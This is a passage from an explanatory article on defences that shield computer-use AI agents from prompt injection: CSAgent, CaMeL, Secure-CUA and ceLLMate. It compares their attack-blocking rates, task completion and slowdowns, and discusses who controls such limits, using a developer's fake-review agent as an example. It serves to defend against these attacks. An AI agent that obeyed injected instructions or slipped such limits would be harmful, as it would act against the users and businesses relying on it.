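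With CSAgent, a language model drafts the rules while the application is in development, so that developers can review them. Writing new rules for each task would be less consistent. When the researchers had a model generate rules for the same function several times, the versions were only about 76% similar. CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks in their tests. It assumes that the user is honest and that the operating system and applications are trustworthy. For programs with a graphical interface, the drafting tool also needs the source code, which a travel firm won't have for an airline's website.

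The published costs vary widely, partly because the tests do.

| Design | Tested on | Completed tasks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for computer use | 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it | 28.4% in one attempt; 56.9% within five | not compared here |
| Secure-CUA | 400 web tasks, no attacks | 53.55%, compared with 55.12% unprotected | about three times as long |
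| ceLLMate | GitLab | not measured | page navigation 7.25% to 15% slower |
| CSAgent | Command-line, API and phone tasks | 9.33% lower | 6.83% slower |

Foerster and colleagues' headline figure, that CaMeL retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, comes from the five-attempt result. That result applies only if someone can pick out the attempt that worked. A travel firm can't buy five different tickets and keep only the correct one, so the 28.4% figure is more relevant. In Choudhary and colleagues' web tests, CaMeL completed only 13.17% of tasks.

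Secure-CUA's average loss was only 1.57 percentage points, in large part because Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on all four websites with the protection than without it, by 20.4 points on one and 6.2 on another. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have lost more than five points on average. That is still a modest loss for such a strong guarantee, and far smaller than CaMeL's. The slower speed may bother users more, since a task took about seven minutes instead of a little over two.

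### Limits the developer controls

Whoever controls these measures decides whom they protect. An honest travel firm can use them to protect its customers from prompt injections and its money from a faulty agent. It can also restrict its clerks, since they don't control the agent's machine.

A dishonest developer can leave the limits out, or keep them and still do harm. Someone who builds an agent to post fake reviews can run it in a perfectly isolated virtual machine with an allow list of review sites. The isolation protects the developer's own computer but doesn't stop the fake reviews from reaching the public.

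Outsiders are protected from such a developer only if someone else controls the limits. A company that hosts the browser could in principle do this, but OpenAI currently tells developers who rent a browser to use the host's network rules themselves, and in OpenAI's own hosted browser the developer's application approves which sites the agent may visit. The website that the agent uses is better placed to enforce limits. An airline, for example, can cap bookings per account on its own servers, and the cap applies whatever software the developer runs.
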